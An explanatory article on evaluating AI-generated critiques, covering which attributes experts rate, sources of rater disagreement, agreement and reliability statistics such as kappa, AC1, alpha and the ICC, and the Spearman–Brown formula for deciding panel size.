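# How many expert raters, and which way of combining their ratings, give reliable judgements of AI-generated critiques

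## What experts judge when they rate an AI-generated critique

An AI-generated critique is a text in which an AI system points out problems in professional work, such as a bug in a program, a dangerous prescription in a clinical record, or a missing control group in a research paper. Scientific conferences have begun to use such critiques in peer review, and AI developers have trained models to find faults in code that other models write. Judging these critiques requires knowledge of the field, so studies ask experts to rate them. The experts often disagree, so a score can depend more on who gave it than on the critique. How many experts a study needs depends first on what it asks them to judge.

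An invented case will serve for the basic terms. A hospital writes a discharge letter about a 71-year-old man who has had pneumonia. The letter lists an allergy to penicillin. It prescribes five more days of two antibiotics, amoxicillin and clarithromycin, tells the man to go on taking simvastatin for his cholesterol, and in its last line books a chest X-ray in six weeks. An AI system reads the letter and writes:

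> (1) The letter prescribes amoxicillin, a penicillin, to a patient with a penicillin allergy. (2) It uses the abbreviation "CAP" without explaining it. (3) It arranges no follow-up.

Point 1 is true and serious. Point 2 is true but trivial, since doctors know that CAP means community-acquired pneumonia. Point 3 is false, because the X-ray is the follow-up. The critique also omits that doctors should not prescribe clarithromycin with simvastatin. Clarithromycin slows the breakdown of simvastatin, which can build up and destroy muscle tissue.

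The letter is the *document*, the AI system is the *critic*, the text it writes is the *critique*, and each numbered point is a *claim*. An expert who judges the critique is a *rater*, and several raters form a *panel*. Here is how a panel of three might respond, with overall usefulness rated from 1 to 7.

| | Hospital physician | Family doctor | Pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim 1 (allergy) | correct, significant | correct, significant | correct, significant |
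| Claim 2 (abbreviation) | correct, not significant | correct, marginally significant | correct, not significant |
| Claim 3 (follow-up) | incorrect | correct, significant | incorrect |
| Did the critique miss anything serious? | no | no | yes |
| Overall usefulness | 5 | 6 | 2 |

The average is 4.3, and it hides nearly everything of interest in the table.

### The attributes of a critique

Three of the attributes that experts usually rate, correctness, significance and evidence, apply to single claims. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists judged critiques of research papers claim by claim. A claim is correct if its main point is right and clearly stated, and a rater with "any slight doubt" has to choose "Not Correct". Significance has three levels: an insightful point that would improve the paper, a marginal one such as a typo,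 and one so minor that it should not be in the review. For evidence, raters answer yes or no to whether quotations or concrete reasoning support the point.

Each rater answers the questions in that order and stops rating a claim once it fails one. This is sensible, since there is little point in rating the significance of a false claim, but it means that raters can end up rating the significance of different claims. In the example, only the family doctor rates the significance of claim 3.

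Raters judge completeness and overall usefulness for the critique as a whole. Usefulness is hard to rate because raters must weigh the other attributes against each other. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), the OpenAI paper on the code critic CriticGPT, illustrates this with two critiques of one faulty program. One correctly describes a serious bug but adds a false claim, while the other makes two minor quibbles and no errors. The study therefore had raters assess missed problems, invented problems and nitpicks separately before giving an overall rating.

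Even raters who agree on the separate attributes can combine them into different overall scores. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, asked participants in NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference, to rate the reviews that human referees had written. Each rater gave an overall score from 1 to 7 and four attribute scores: understanding of the paper, coverage, substantiation and constructiveness. The researchers fitted a single rule that turns attribute scores into an overall score. Raters' overall scores differed from the rule's by about 0.45 points on average. Some of that gap may come from carelessness, but some must come from real differences in what raters care about.

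Completeness is the hardest attribute to judge. A rater can check whether a claim is correct by comparing it with the document, but checking whether a critique is complete requires a list of everything wrong with the document. To make that list, the rater has to critique the document again, more thoroughly than the critic did. The hospital physician and the family doctor answered "no" to the question about missed problems, which means only that they didn't know of any.

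Experts also differ widely in the criticisms they make of the same paper. Kim and colleagues estimate that when two human reviewers criticised the same paper, only 25.8% of one reviewer's claims had a counterpart in the other's review. Two raters who each judge a critique against their own list of criticisms are therefore comparing it with largely different lists.

One way round this is to use a *reference error*, which the organisers already know is in the document. McAleese and colleagues paid programmers to insert bugs and describe them, and raters saw the description while they judged whether each critique had found the bug. Raters agreed more on this question than on the other attributes. But it is a narrower question than completeness, because a critique of the discharge letter could catch a planted allergy error and still miss the simvastatin.

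### Three questions for a panel

Raters can often look up whether a claim in a critique is right. For example, anyone who reads the discharge letter to its last line will find the X-ray mentioned there. One careful and competent rater may be enough for such claims, and a second guards against carelessness. Adding more raters helps little if none of them has the knowledge needed to judge the claim.

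Rating an AI-generated critique takes judgement, because there is no final answer to check. Raters have to weigh a life-saving warning against a false alarm, and they weigh these differently, so any one rater's score partly reflects that rater. A usable score therefore has to average the ratings of several people.

To find out which of two critics is better on average, a study needs critiques of many documents. A critic may do well on one document by luck, or because the document contains the sort of error that critic is good at finding. Across many documents, the errors in individual scores partly cancel, so one or two raters per document may be enough to compare the critics, though not to judge any one critique reliably. Having twenty raters score critiques of the same document gives much better evidence about those critiques, but very little about which critic is better on average.

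Much confusion about panel size comes from carrying an answer over from one of these questions to another.

### Agreement, reliability and validity

*Agreement* is how often raters give the same rating to the same thing. The physician and the pharmacist agree on the correctness of all three claims above, and the physician and the family doctor agree on two. Statisticians use coefficients to correct such counts for agreement by chance.

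Raters can agree closely and still give useless scores. Goldberg and colleagues observe that a panel whose members all give the middle score out of laziness is very consistent. Such a panel lacks *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the things rated. If every critique gets a 4, the scores don't distinguish good critiques from bad ones.

Their conference data give a worked example. They model each score as a sum,

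score = quality of the review + strictness of the rater + remainder,

where *strictness* is a rater's tendency to score lower than colleagues do on the same material, and the remainder is whatever is peculiar to this rater on this review. For raters who had refereed the same paper, the variance of strictness was 0.43 times the variance of quality, and the variance of the remainder was 1.47 times. The share due to quality is then 1 / (1 + 0.43 + 1.47), or about 34%. Roughly a third of the variation in single scores came from the reviews, and the other two thirds from the raters and from chance. The model is crude, since it treats strictness as a fixed number of points that a rater takes off everywhere, but the proportions are sobering.

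*Validity* is whether a score measures what it is meant to measure. To test this, Goldberg and colleagues lengthened ten reviews from an average of 268 words to 755 without adding information, by repeating the summary, copying in the paper's abstract and writing out the form's headings as sentences. They then randomly assigned 458 raters to score either the original or the padded version of a review. The mean overall score was 3.73 for the originals and 4.29 for the padded versions. Among the attributes, coverage, the one closest to completeness, rose most, by 0.83 points on a five-point scale. Raters seem to treat length as a sign of completeness when they can't see what is missing.

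If the raters on a panel share a preference for longer critiques, their ratings could be very reliable and still partly measure length. Adding raters would not help, because averaging removes only the errors that differ from rater to rater. This matters especially for AI critics, which can easily produce any amount of text.

### Four sources of disagreement

The three raters in the example disagree for different reasons, and each reason has its own remedy.

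The family doctor marked claim 3 correct because he overlooked the last line. This is a *slip*, a mistake that a rater would correct on a second look. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) describes disagreement caused by slips as random, because it comes from passing inattention or fatigue, and separates it from systematic disagreement, which stable biases or an unclear rulebook cause repeatedly. Averaging and second opinions work best against slips. To find out how common slips are, a study has to show the same rater the same material twice, and few do. In one pathology study, doctors who looked at the same breast biopsies twice repeated their own diagnosis for only 53% of the borderline (atypia) cases.

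A rater's strictness shows only over many critiques. The pharmacist may have given a 2 because of the missed drug interaction, or because she gives everybody low marks. How much strictness matters seems to depend on the question raters are asked. In the conference model above, it accounts for about 15% of the variation in scores. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed some 61,000 judgements in which physicians decided whether an AI system's medical answer met a stated criterion. The physicians were rating answers rather than critiques, but the identity of the physician explained only 2.4% of the variation. Raters probably have far more room to be harsh on a broad seven-point scale than on a narrow yes-or-no question.

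The pharmacist and her colleagues disagree about missed problems because they have *different knowledge*. *Different Tastes of Entities* (2024), which examines why people label names in a text differently, distinguishes a gap in knowledge, which lasts until someone with the knowledge fills it, from a slip, which closer inspection fixes. This is also the case where a majority vote does harm, because two of the three raters wrongly say that the critique missed nothing serious. The organisers would do better to choose raters whose knowledge fits the document, or to let the pharmacist explain her judgement before anyone counts votes.

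*Different professional standards* remain even when all the raters have read carefully and know the same facts. If a local rule requires the family doctor to spell out abbreviations in letters, he has a reason to rate claim 2 higher than the others do. Kim and colleagues report a real case from particle physics, in which an AI critic complained that a paper gave too little detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. The expert agreed that the details were missing but called the comment irrelevant, because researchers at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, keep them internal and nobody expects them to be published. A rater from a field that does expect this could fairly have called the claim significant. Averaging the two ratings would give a score that reflects neither rater's standard. Somebody has to decide whose standard counts or report the ratings separately.

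In practice, an annotator's error can be hard to distinguish from a label that follows different guidelines. Many of the labels that *Different Tastes of Entities* counts as annotators' errors in its Bavarian texts would have been acceptable under some versions of the guidelines for English.

Some disagreement comes from the task rather than from rater error. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) treats ambiguous instructions as a separate problem, to be fixed by rewriting the instructions rather than retraining or replacing the annotators. Missing information has a similar effect. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the medical question was vague or lacked context, against 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. The figure was almost the same, 13.4%, where the question was clear but the medicine itself was uncertain. Vague tasks also add to the other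 causes of disagreement. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), which sorts disagreement by whether it arises from the data, the task or the annotator, notes that ambiguous wording can lead people from different groups to systematically different readings. It is therefore worth checking the form, and whether the raters have the whole document, before attributing disagreement to the panel.

### Scoring alone or side by side

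A rater can score each critique alone (an absolute rating) or compare critiques of the same document. McAleese and colleagues combined the two. Their raters saw four critiques of one program at once and scored each from 1 to 7. For the overall score, they judged how good each critique was "relative to the others". The researchers then used only the score differences within each set of four, reasoning that people rate more consistently within a comparison than across separate sessions.

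This helps because some parts of the sum given earlier cancel. When one rater scores two critiques of the same document, both scores include the rater's strictness and the document's difficulty, so subtracting one score from the other removes them. The remainders stay. With the conference figures, the share of variation due to quality rises from about 34% for single scores to 1 / (1 + 1.47), or about 41%, for differences between two scores by the same rater. The gain is modest because strictness was not the largest source of error.

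Raters still disagree about which of two critiques is better. In the conference study, when two raters scored the same two reviews and neither gave them equal scores, they ranked the reviews in opposite orders about 30% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. McAleese and colleagues likewise found low agreement on overall preference between critiques of ordinary faulty code, but much better agreement when raters had a reference error.

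Side-by-side rating is the better way to choose between two critics, but it doesn't show whether either is fit for use. A hospital that wants to know whether a critic's warnings are worth a doctor's time needs an absolute rating.

Under either method, raters should not know who wrote the critique. McAleese and colleagues found that people who rated their own critiques usually gave them higher scores than independent raters did, and they let nobody rate their own work in the final evaluation. In the conference study, authors also scored reviews that recommended accepting their paper 1.4 points higher, out of 7, than reviews that recommended rejecting it, even though the paired reviews were of similar length and other raters had thought them about equally good. Neither finding concerns the label "AI" itself, but many experts have firm opinions about AI, favourable or hostile, and those opinions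 can affect the score if the label is visible.

Removing the labels from AI-written critiques may not stop raters from recognising them. Kim and colleagues' survey form showed names such as "AI Reviewer 1", but their raters could have guessed even without the names, because each AI-written claim had headings for its main point, criterion and evidence, while the human claims were plain paragraphs. Putting every critique into the same layout removes the most obvious clue. Organisers can then check whether the raters were blind by asking them, once they have finished, to guess which critiques an AI system wrote, and seeing whether they do much better than chance.

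## How disagreement between raters is measured

The simplest measure is *percent agreement*, the share of cases in which two raters give the same rating. Kim and colleagues had a second scientist rate 908 of the claims in their study, and the two scientists agreed on whether a claim was correct 85.8% of the time. The study also reports two coefficients that correct for chance agreement. Cohen's kappa is 0.28, which the study labels "fair", but Gwet's AC1 is 0.82, which it labels "almost perfect".

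The arithmetic is right in both cases. The published figures imply that both raters called 743 claims correct, both called 36 not correct, and they split on 129. If the split cases divide evenly between the two raters, the full table is:

| | Second rater: correct | Second rater: not correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: correct | 743 | 64.5 | 807.5 |
| First rater: not correct | 64.5 | 36 | 100.5 |
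| Total | 807.5 | 100.5 | 908 |

Percent agreement is (743 + 36) / 908, or 85.8%.

### What counts as agreement by chance

Kappa and AC1 share one formula:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The two coefficients differ only in their definition of chance agreement.

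Cohen's kappa adjusts observed agreement for the agreement expected if two raters assigned labels at random, each using every label as often as the corresponding actual rater did. In the table, each rater called 88.9% of claims correct. Random raters would both say "correct" for 0.889 × 0.889 = 79.1% of claims and both say "not correct" for 0.111 × 0.111 = 1.2%, so chance agreement is 80.3%. With observed agreement of 0.858, kappa is (0.858 − 0.803) / (1 − 0.803) = 0.28.

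Kilem Gwet, who devised AC1, assumed that raters guess on only some claims and that a guess is equally likely to be either label, so a guess produces agreement half the time. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet estimated it as four times the product of the two labels' shares, which is 0 if every claim gets the same label and 1 if the labels split evenly. Here it is 4 × 0.889 × 0.111, or about 39%. Chance agreement is half of that, 19.7%, and AC1 is (0.858 − 0.197) / (1 − 0.197) = 0.82.

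If both raters call the same share of claims correct, as in this table, the two chance figures add up to 1. As one label becomes more common, kappa's chance agreement climbs towards 100% and AC1's falls towards zero. When the labels split evenly, both are 50% and the coefficients coincide, as an invented comparison with the same percent agreement shows:

| | Percent agreement | Chance agreement in kappa | Kappa | Chance agreement in AC1 | AC1 |
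|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89% of labels "correct" (real) | 85.8% | 80.3% | 0.28 | 19.7% | 0.82 |
| 50% of labels "correct" (invented) | 85.8% | 50% | 0.72 | 50% | 0.72 |

Statisticians call this skewed-labels problem the kappa paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* warns that it can appear once one label accounts for more than about 60% of cases. Ratings of any reasonably good critic will exceed that share, because most of its claims will be correct and so get the same label.

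### Whether to report AC1

The argument for AC1 is that kappa seems to be lowered by something raters can't control. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a study of personality disorder diagnoses that Gwet co-wrote, reports that four pairs of clinicians agreed on schizoid personality disorder in 88% to 100% of cases. For one pair, kappa was only 0.57, while AC1 was 0.76.

The best evidence for AC1 comes from an experiment with known right answers. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, had more than 300 people judge online which of several bars was the longest. Two people who guess will agree on the wrong bar about as often as on the right one, so the researchers took chance agreement to be twice the agreement on wrong answers. They subtracted this from percent agreement to get what they call true reliability.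 Across 384 sets of 100 paired ratings, true reliability averaged 0.56, AC1 0.60 and kappa 0.24. In the most lopsided sets, where the answers were split 99 to 1, true reliability was 0.56 and AC1 was 0.62, but kappa fell to 0.04.

That is a strong result, but plain percent agreement tracked the differences between sets better than AC1 did. Also, what Zhao and colleagues call true reliability is agreement with chance agreement removed, which can be high even when the ratings hardly distinguish one item from another. Two raters who agree on 99 easy items and disagree on the hundredth would score very well by this standard.

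A problem with AC1 is that it can be high even when raters do no work. Suppose two raters never read the claims and each marks 89% of them correct at random. They would agree on 80.3% of claims. Kappa would be 0, as it should be, but AC1 would be 0.75, which makes the real scientists' 0.82 much less impressive. A defender of AC1 can reply that nobody rates this way on purpose, the main argument of Zhao and colleagues. But a tired expert who accepts almost anything plausible comes fairly close to it.

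Kappa also measures whether raters agree about which claims are *false*, which matters a great deal for critiques. The two scientists gave 201 verdicts of "not correct" in total, and the other scientist agreed with 72 of those. So when one scientist rejected a claim, the chance that the other rejected it too was 36%, against 11% for claims in general. If both raters reject the same share of claims, kappa is exactly this rise of 25 percentage points divided by the largest possible rise, 89 points, which gives 0.28. AC1 can fail to reflect differences in this kind of agreement. In the same study, kappa was 0.47 for claims written by AI systems and 0.12 for claims by human reviewers, while AC1 was 0.84 and 0.81.

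AC1 summarises fairly well how often raters agree, but it is a poor guide to whether they can pick out the bad claims. It is reasonable to report AC1, but not alone. *Inter-rater reliability of stress signatures in exfoliated primary dentition*, a study of growth marks in children's teeth, reports both AC1 and kappa. Publishing the counts for each combination of labels is better, because readers can then calculate either coefficient and see how often the raters agreed on the rarer label.

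### Ratings on a scale

Percent agreement and ordinary kappa treat a 6 against a 7 as no better than a 1 against a 7. For overall usefulness scores this is a serious defect. Suppose the hospital physician, the family doctor and the pharmacist from the earlier example rate four more critiques from 1 to 7:

| | Physician | Family doctor | Pharmacist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critique A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
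| Critique B | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Critique C | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Critique D | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Average | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

No two raters gave any critique the same score, so percent agreement is zero, but all three clearly think D is better than A.

*Krippendorff's alpha* takes the size of each disagreement into account:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

For scores like these, disagreement is usually measured as the squared difference between two scores. This averages 3.5 for two scores of the same critique and 8 for two scores picked from anywhere in the table, so alpha is 1 − 3.5/8 = 0.56. If every mismatch counted equally, as it does for labels with no order, alpha would be −0.10.

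Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on evaluating AI systems, recommends alpha for messy data because it works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. But alpha has the same problem with skewed labels as kappa. Both are 0.28 for the 908 claims because they calculate chance agreement in almost the same way. For two raters using an ordered scale, *weighted kappa* is a similar measure that penalises large differences more than small ones.

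### The four main forms of the ICC

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) measures reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences in quality. To calculate it, one splits each score into quality, the rater's strictness and a remainder, as in the conference model.

In the table above, the remainder is what is left of each score after allowing for the critique's average and the rater's average, and its variance is 1.0. The critiques' averages (2, 3, 5 and 6) have a variance of 3.33. Some of that is remainder that three raters have not fully averaged out, 1.0 / 3 = 0.33, which leaves 3.0 for quality. The raters' averages (4, 5 and 3) have a variance of 1.0, and subtracting 1.0 / 4 = 0.25 in the same way leaves 0.75 for strictness. These three numbers give four different ICCs:

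| | One rater | Average of three raters |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75 | 3 / (3 + 0.33) = 0.90 |
| Absolute agreement | 3 / (3 + 0.75 + 1) = 0.63 | 3 / (3 + 0.25 + 0.33) = 0.84 |

*Consistency* leaves out differences in strictness between raters. It suits a ranking in which the same raters score every critique, since a harsh pharmacist lowers all the scores alike. *Absolute agreement* counts those differences as error. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* explains that researchers need absolute agreement when they compare scores with a fixed mark. If the hospital uses only critiques that score at least 5, whether a critique is used can depend on whether the pharmacist or the family doctor scored it. Absolute agreement is also the safer choice if different raters score different critiques, because strictness then affects the ranking.

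Whether to report the ICC for one rater or for the average of several depends on how people will use the scores. *Better Together*, which tested a rating form for intelligence reports, makes this point and notes that the average always gives the higher figure. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, where three raters scored AI answers for spinal surgery patients, the ICC for quality was 0.52 for one rater and 0.77 for the average of three, while the ICC for relevance was 0.15 and 0.35. The 0.77 applies only to the averaged scores, so it does not show that a hospital can rely on one doctor's score.

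An ICC is therefore nearly meaningless unless its form is reported, since the twelve scores above give values from 0.63 to 0.90 depending on the form. *Systematic CT evaluation of reduction and hardware positioning*, a study of heel fractures, is a good model for reporting an ICC. It names the form and justifies each choice: every rater scored every case, the results should hold for other clinicians, the scores themselves had to match, and future studies would use more than one rater.

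### When all the critiques are similar

Because the ICC is a share, it depends on the critiques as much as on the raters. Suppose a rater's score is typically off by about one point, which is an error variance of 1.0. If the critiques' true quality has a variance of 1.0, the ICC for one rater is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.50. If the critiques are similar in quality, with a variance of 0.1, the ICC is only 0.1 / (0.1 + 1) = 0.09, even though the raters' error is the same.

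Studies of AI critics will often report a low ICC, however skilled their experts are, because a strong critic may write critiques that are nearly all good and so differ little in quality. The low kappa for the 908 claims has a similar cause, since 89% of the yes-or-no labels are "yes" and so they vary little.

The low figure isn't a mistake. It correctly indicates that the scores can't rank these critiques. But it is no evidence of careless rating, and replacing the raters would probably not help. To separate the two possibilities, a study can report the *standard error of measurement*, the typical size of the error in a score, which the Stanford chapter gives as:

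standard error of measurement = standard deviation of the scores × √(1 − reliability)

The standard error of measurement is √2.0 × √0.50 for the varied critiques and √1.1 × √0.91 for the similar ones, or about one point in both cases. A hospital that wants to know how far to trust a score of 5 would learn more from this error than from either ICC.

### When the critiques come from very different systems

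Adding critiques from a much worse critic can raise a low ICC. The similar critiques have a true variance of 0.1 and an ICC of 0.09. If pooling them with critiques from critics of very different quality raises the true variance by 3.0, the ICC becomes 3.1 / 4.1 = 0.76. The raters are no better than before at telling one critic's critiques apart.

Kapoor, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-rated accuracy and safety of patient-facing dental radiology responses*, give a very clear real case. Three radiologists rated the answers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot to 20 patients' questions about dental X-rays, 60 answers in all. For accuracy, the absolute-agreement ICC was 0.976 for one rater and 0.992 for the average of three, which looks like near-perfect measurement. The ratings behind it were these:

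| Accuracy rating | ChatGPT | Gemini | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 59 | 60 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Knowing only which system wrote an answer is enough to predict 179 of the 180 ratings. The ICC is zero for Gemini's answers alone and undefined for each of the other two systems, because their scores do not vary. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their figures mainly reflect agreement on the differences between systems, not the ability to distinguish between answers from the same system.

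When the researchers went back over the answers, they found outdated or unqualified advice about lead aprons and thyroid collars in 12 of Gemini's 20 answers and 11 of Copilot's. Almost every answer from these two systems had nevertheless received a 4 for accuracy from all three radiologists, whether or not it contained the bad advice. The radiologists may have recognised each system by its formatting, which the study had kept, and rated the system instead of the answer. The study did not check whether they could recognise the systems.

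The remedy is to calculate the ICC separately for each critic and report it beside the pooled ICC. If a critic's own ICC is low but the pooled ICC is high, the scores may support ranking one critic above another, but they are no use for identifying which of that critic's critiques are bad.

### Where the thresholds come from

Studies usually interpret their coefficients with ready-made labels. Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed the best-known set, for kappa, in 1977: slight agreement up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80, and almost perfect above that. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch admitted these bands were arbitrary but thought them useful as a guide.

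The bands aren't suited to AC1, which is usually higher than kappa on the same data. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls their use for AC1 inappropriate. For example, agreement on the 908 claims was labelled "almost perfect", but agreement between the random raters described above would have been labelled "substantial".

The thresholds for alpha, 0.67 and 0.80, come from Klaus Krippendorff's advice on content analysis, the systematic coding of texts such as news reports. He suggested relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.80. These too are conventions, and researchers apply them loosely. For example, in *Clinical evaluation of large language model recommendations in melanoma*, Babic, Umihanic and colleagues (2026) had four oncologists rate AI treatment recommendations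 and described the resulting alpha of 0.63 as acceptable, though it is below both thresholds. They also reported an AC2 of 0.70; AC2 is the version of AC1 for ordered scales.

Researchers use different scales to label ICC values. Kapoor and colleagues describe their ICC of 0.696 for clarity as moderate, but it would count as good on the scale used in the heel fracture study, which runs from poor (below 0.40) through fair and good to excellent (0.75 and above).

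It makes more sense to base the threshold for alpha on the error that a decision can tolerate. Beckler, Thumser and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability in evaluator-based tests*, did this for a task in which people timed events in videos. They took 300 measurements averaged from three experts and simulated 4,900 evaluators who made different mixtures of constant and random errors. This gave them the worst error that an evaluator might be making at each level of alpha. When they tested newly trained people, all of them had an alpha above 0.9, which passes the usual threshold of 0.80, but one still made errors too large for the purpose. The threshold based on tolerable error excluded that person.

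Suppose again that the hospital uses only critiques that score at least 5, and one rater's score has a standard error of one point. If the errors follow a bell curve, a critique that deserves a 4 will pass about one time in six. That may be acceptable if a weak critique wastes a minute of a doctor's time, but not if a doctor might stop a patient's medicine because of it. A study that compares two critics over hundreds of documents can accept much larger errors in each score, provided they don't favour one of the critics.

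## How many raters one score needs

In the hospital example, one rater's score is typically off by a point, so a critique that deserves a 4 passes the threshold of 5 about one time in six. If four raters score the critique and their errors are independent, their average is typically off by half a point, and the critique passes about one time in 44. The number of raters a score needs depends on how reliable one rater is and how reliable the score has to be. Charles Spearman and William Brown each published a formula in 1910 that relates these three quantities.

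### The Spearman–Brown formula

Let V be the variance of quality across the critiques, and E the variance of one rater's errors, which include strictness as well as the remainder. The reliability of one rater is

ρ = V / (V + E)

Averaging the scores of k raters leaves V unchanged, because they all rate the same critiques. It divides E by k, because independent errors partly cancel. The reliability of the average is

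R = V / (V + E/k)

Dividing top and bottom by V + E turns V into ρ and E into 1 − ρ. Multiplying both by k then gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

R = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Solved for the number of raters, it becomes

k = R(1 − ρ) / (ρ(1 − R))

There is an easier way to remember this. The ratio of quality variance to error variance grows in proportion to the number of raters. A reliability of 0.8 means a ratio of 4 to 1, and 0.9 means 9 to 1. If one rater has a reliability of 0.5, which is 1 to 1, it takes four raters to reach 0.8 and nine to reach 0.9. Rounded up to whole people, the numbers are:

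| Reliability of one rater (ρ) | Raters needed for R = 0.8 | Raters needed for R = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36 | 81 |
| 0.2 | 16 | 36 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 4 |

Many medical studies use a panel of three raters, which reaches a reliability of 0.8 only if a single rater's reliability is at least 0.57. In the NeurIPS data, where quality accounted for about 34% of the variation in single scores, a review would have needed eight raters to reach 0.8 and 18 to reach 0.9.

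Each added rater raises reliability less than the one before. With ρ = 0.3, reliability is 0.30 for one rater, 0.56 for three, 0.81 for ten and 0.90 for twenty.

Whether a reliability of 0.8 is enough depends on how the scores will be used. If quality and rating errors both follow bell curves, an average with a reliability of 0.5 puts two randomly chosen critiques in the right order 75% of the time. This rises to 85% at 0.8 and 90% at 0.9. Going from 0.8 to 0.9 takes more than twice as many raters and gets about one more comparison in twenty right, which will rarely be worth the money.

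### Checking the formula on published ratings

Few studies report the reliability of expert ratings of AI-written critiques, but several report it for other medical text written by AI systems. In *Assessing the Accuracy and Readability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Responses* (Ran, Guan and colleagues, 2026), four oncologists scored the accuracy of four systems' answers to patients' questions, 100 answers on oesophageal cancer and 100 on gastric cancer. In *The Development and Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation Large Language Model* (Haider, Prabha and colleagues, 2025), three physicians judged the completeness of an AI assistant's answers for patients recovering from surgery.

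| Ratings | Raters | ICC, one rater | ICC, average (published) | Average by the formula | Raters needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran and colleagues, oesophageal | 4 | 0.325 | 0.658 | 0.658 | 9 |
| Ran and colleagues, gastric | 4 | 0.342 | 0.675 | 0.675 | 8 |
| Haider and colleagues, completeness | 3 | 0.643 | 0.844 | 0.844 | 3 |

The formula reproduces the published averages exactly because statistical software calculates both ICCs from the same estimated variances. The match therefore confirms the arithmetic, but it doesn't show that a larger panel would be as reliable as the formula predicts.

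The formula can at least catch misprints. Ran and colleagues report the same 95% confidence interval, 0.557 to 0.768, for the averaged scores on gastric and oesophageal cancer. The formula gives that interval for gastric cancer but 0.533 to 0.756 for oesophageal cancer, so the reported oesophageal interval is probably a copying error.

Testing the formula properly requires new raters. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, twice repeated a well-known exercise in which people rate how similar two words are. Each time, they collected 13 ratings for each of 353 word pairs from paid online workers. Single ratings from the two sets agreed with an alpha of 0.574. Averages of 13 ratings agreed with an alpha of 0.940, close to the 0.946 that the formula predicts from 0.574. They also used only two ratings per pair to predict the alpha for each number of raters from one to 13, and the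 predictions were close to the measured values throughout.

This is good evidence that averaging works as the formula describes. But rating word pairs is much easier than judging a critique, so we can't assume the reliability of 0.574 applies to experts judging critiques.

The formula can also estimate the reliability of one rater when a study publishes only the reliability of its averages. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Quality, readability, and information fidelity*, had three rheumatologists rate 140 consent texts, half written by AI and half by physicians, on 13 items. The researchers regarded an ICC of 0.70 for the average as good, and nine items reached it. But an ICC of 0.70 for the average of three raters implies only 0.44 for one. The least reliable item had an ICC of 0.53 for the average, which implies 0.27 for one rater, so that item would need 11 raters to reach 0.8.

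### How many raters a claim in a paper review needs

Kim and colleagues report kappas rather than ICCs for the scientists who rated claims about research papers. Kappa roughly approximates ρ. Wong and Paritosh cite a 1973 proof that the ICC is equivalent to a kappa that weights disagreements by their squared size. With only two labels, such as "correct" and "not correct", this weighting doesn't change kappa. It does on the three-level significance scale, so kappa is a rougher approximation there.

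| Question | Kappa | Raters per claim for R = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the claim correct? (all claims) | 0.28 | 11 |
| Is the claim correct? (AI-written claims) | 0.47 | 5 |
| Is the claim correct? (human-written claims) | 0.12 | 30 |
| Is the claim significant? | 0.31 | 9 |
| Is there enough evidence for it? | 0.12 | 30 |

The overall figure of 11 raters combines two very different groups. For a study of AI critics, the relevant figure is closer to five, but it comes from only part of the data and is less certain.

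Recruiting thirty raters for the evidence question would not be worthwhile. The two scientists agreed on 88.0% of the claims they rated on this question, and nearly every claim that reached it passed, so even a large panel would mostly confirm that the claims hardly differ.

Even eleven raters per claim would take more expert time than most studies have. The scientists spent 469 hours producing 109 sets of ratings, or about 4.3 hours per set. Each set covers all the claims about one paper, so eleven sets for each of the 82 papers would take roughly 3,900 hours.

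Making each rater more reliable may be cheaper than adding raters. If clearer instructions raised ρ from 0.28 to 0.5, the average of four raters would be about as reliable as the average of eleven is now. Wong and Paritosh expect some readers to feel uneasy about increasing reliability with extra ratings instead of improving the guidelines. They recommend reporting the reliability of single ratings beside that of the average, so that readers can see when a large panel is making up for a poor rating process.

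### What the calculation assumes

The formula assumes that each new rater is as good as those whose reliability the study measured. This assumption becomes less plausible as a panel grows. A hospital may find three pharmacists who know the relevant drugs well, but the next eight will probably know less.

The value of ρ also has to come from material similar to what is being rated. Ran and colleagues calculated theirs from the answers of four AI systems together, and the systems differed widely in accuracy. For oesophageal cancer, 88% of DeepSeek's answers had an average rating of at least 4 out of 5, compared with 36% of Gemini's. Telling apart the answers of a single system would probably take more than the eight or nine oncologists in the table.

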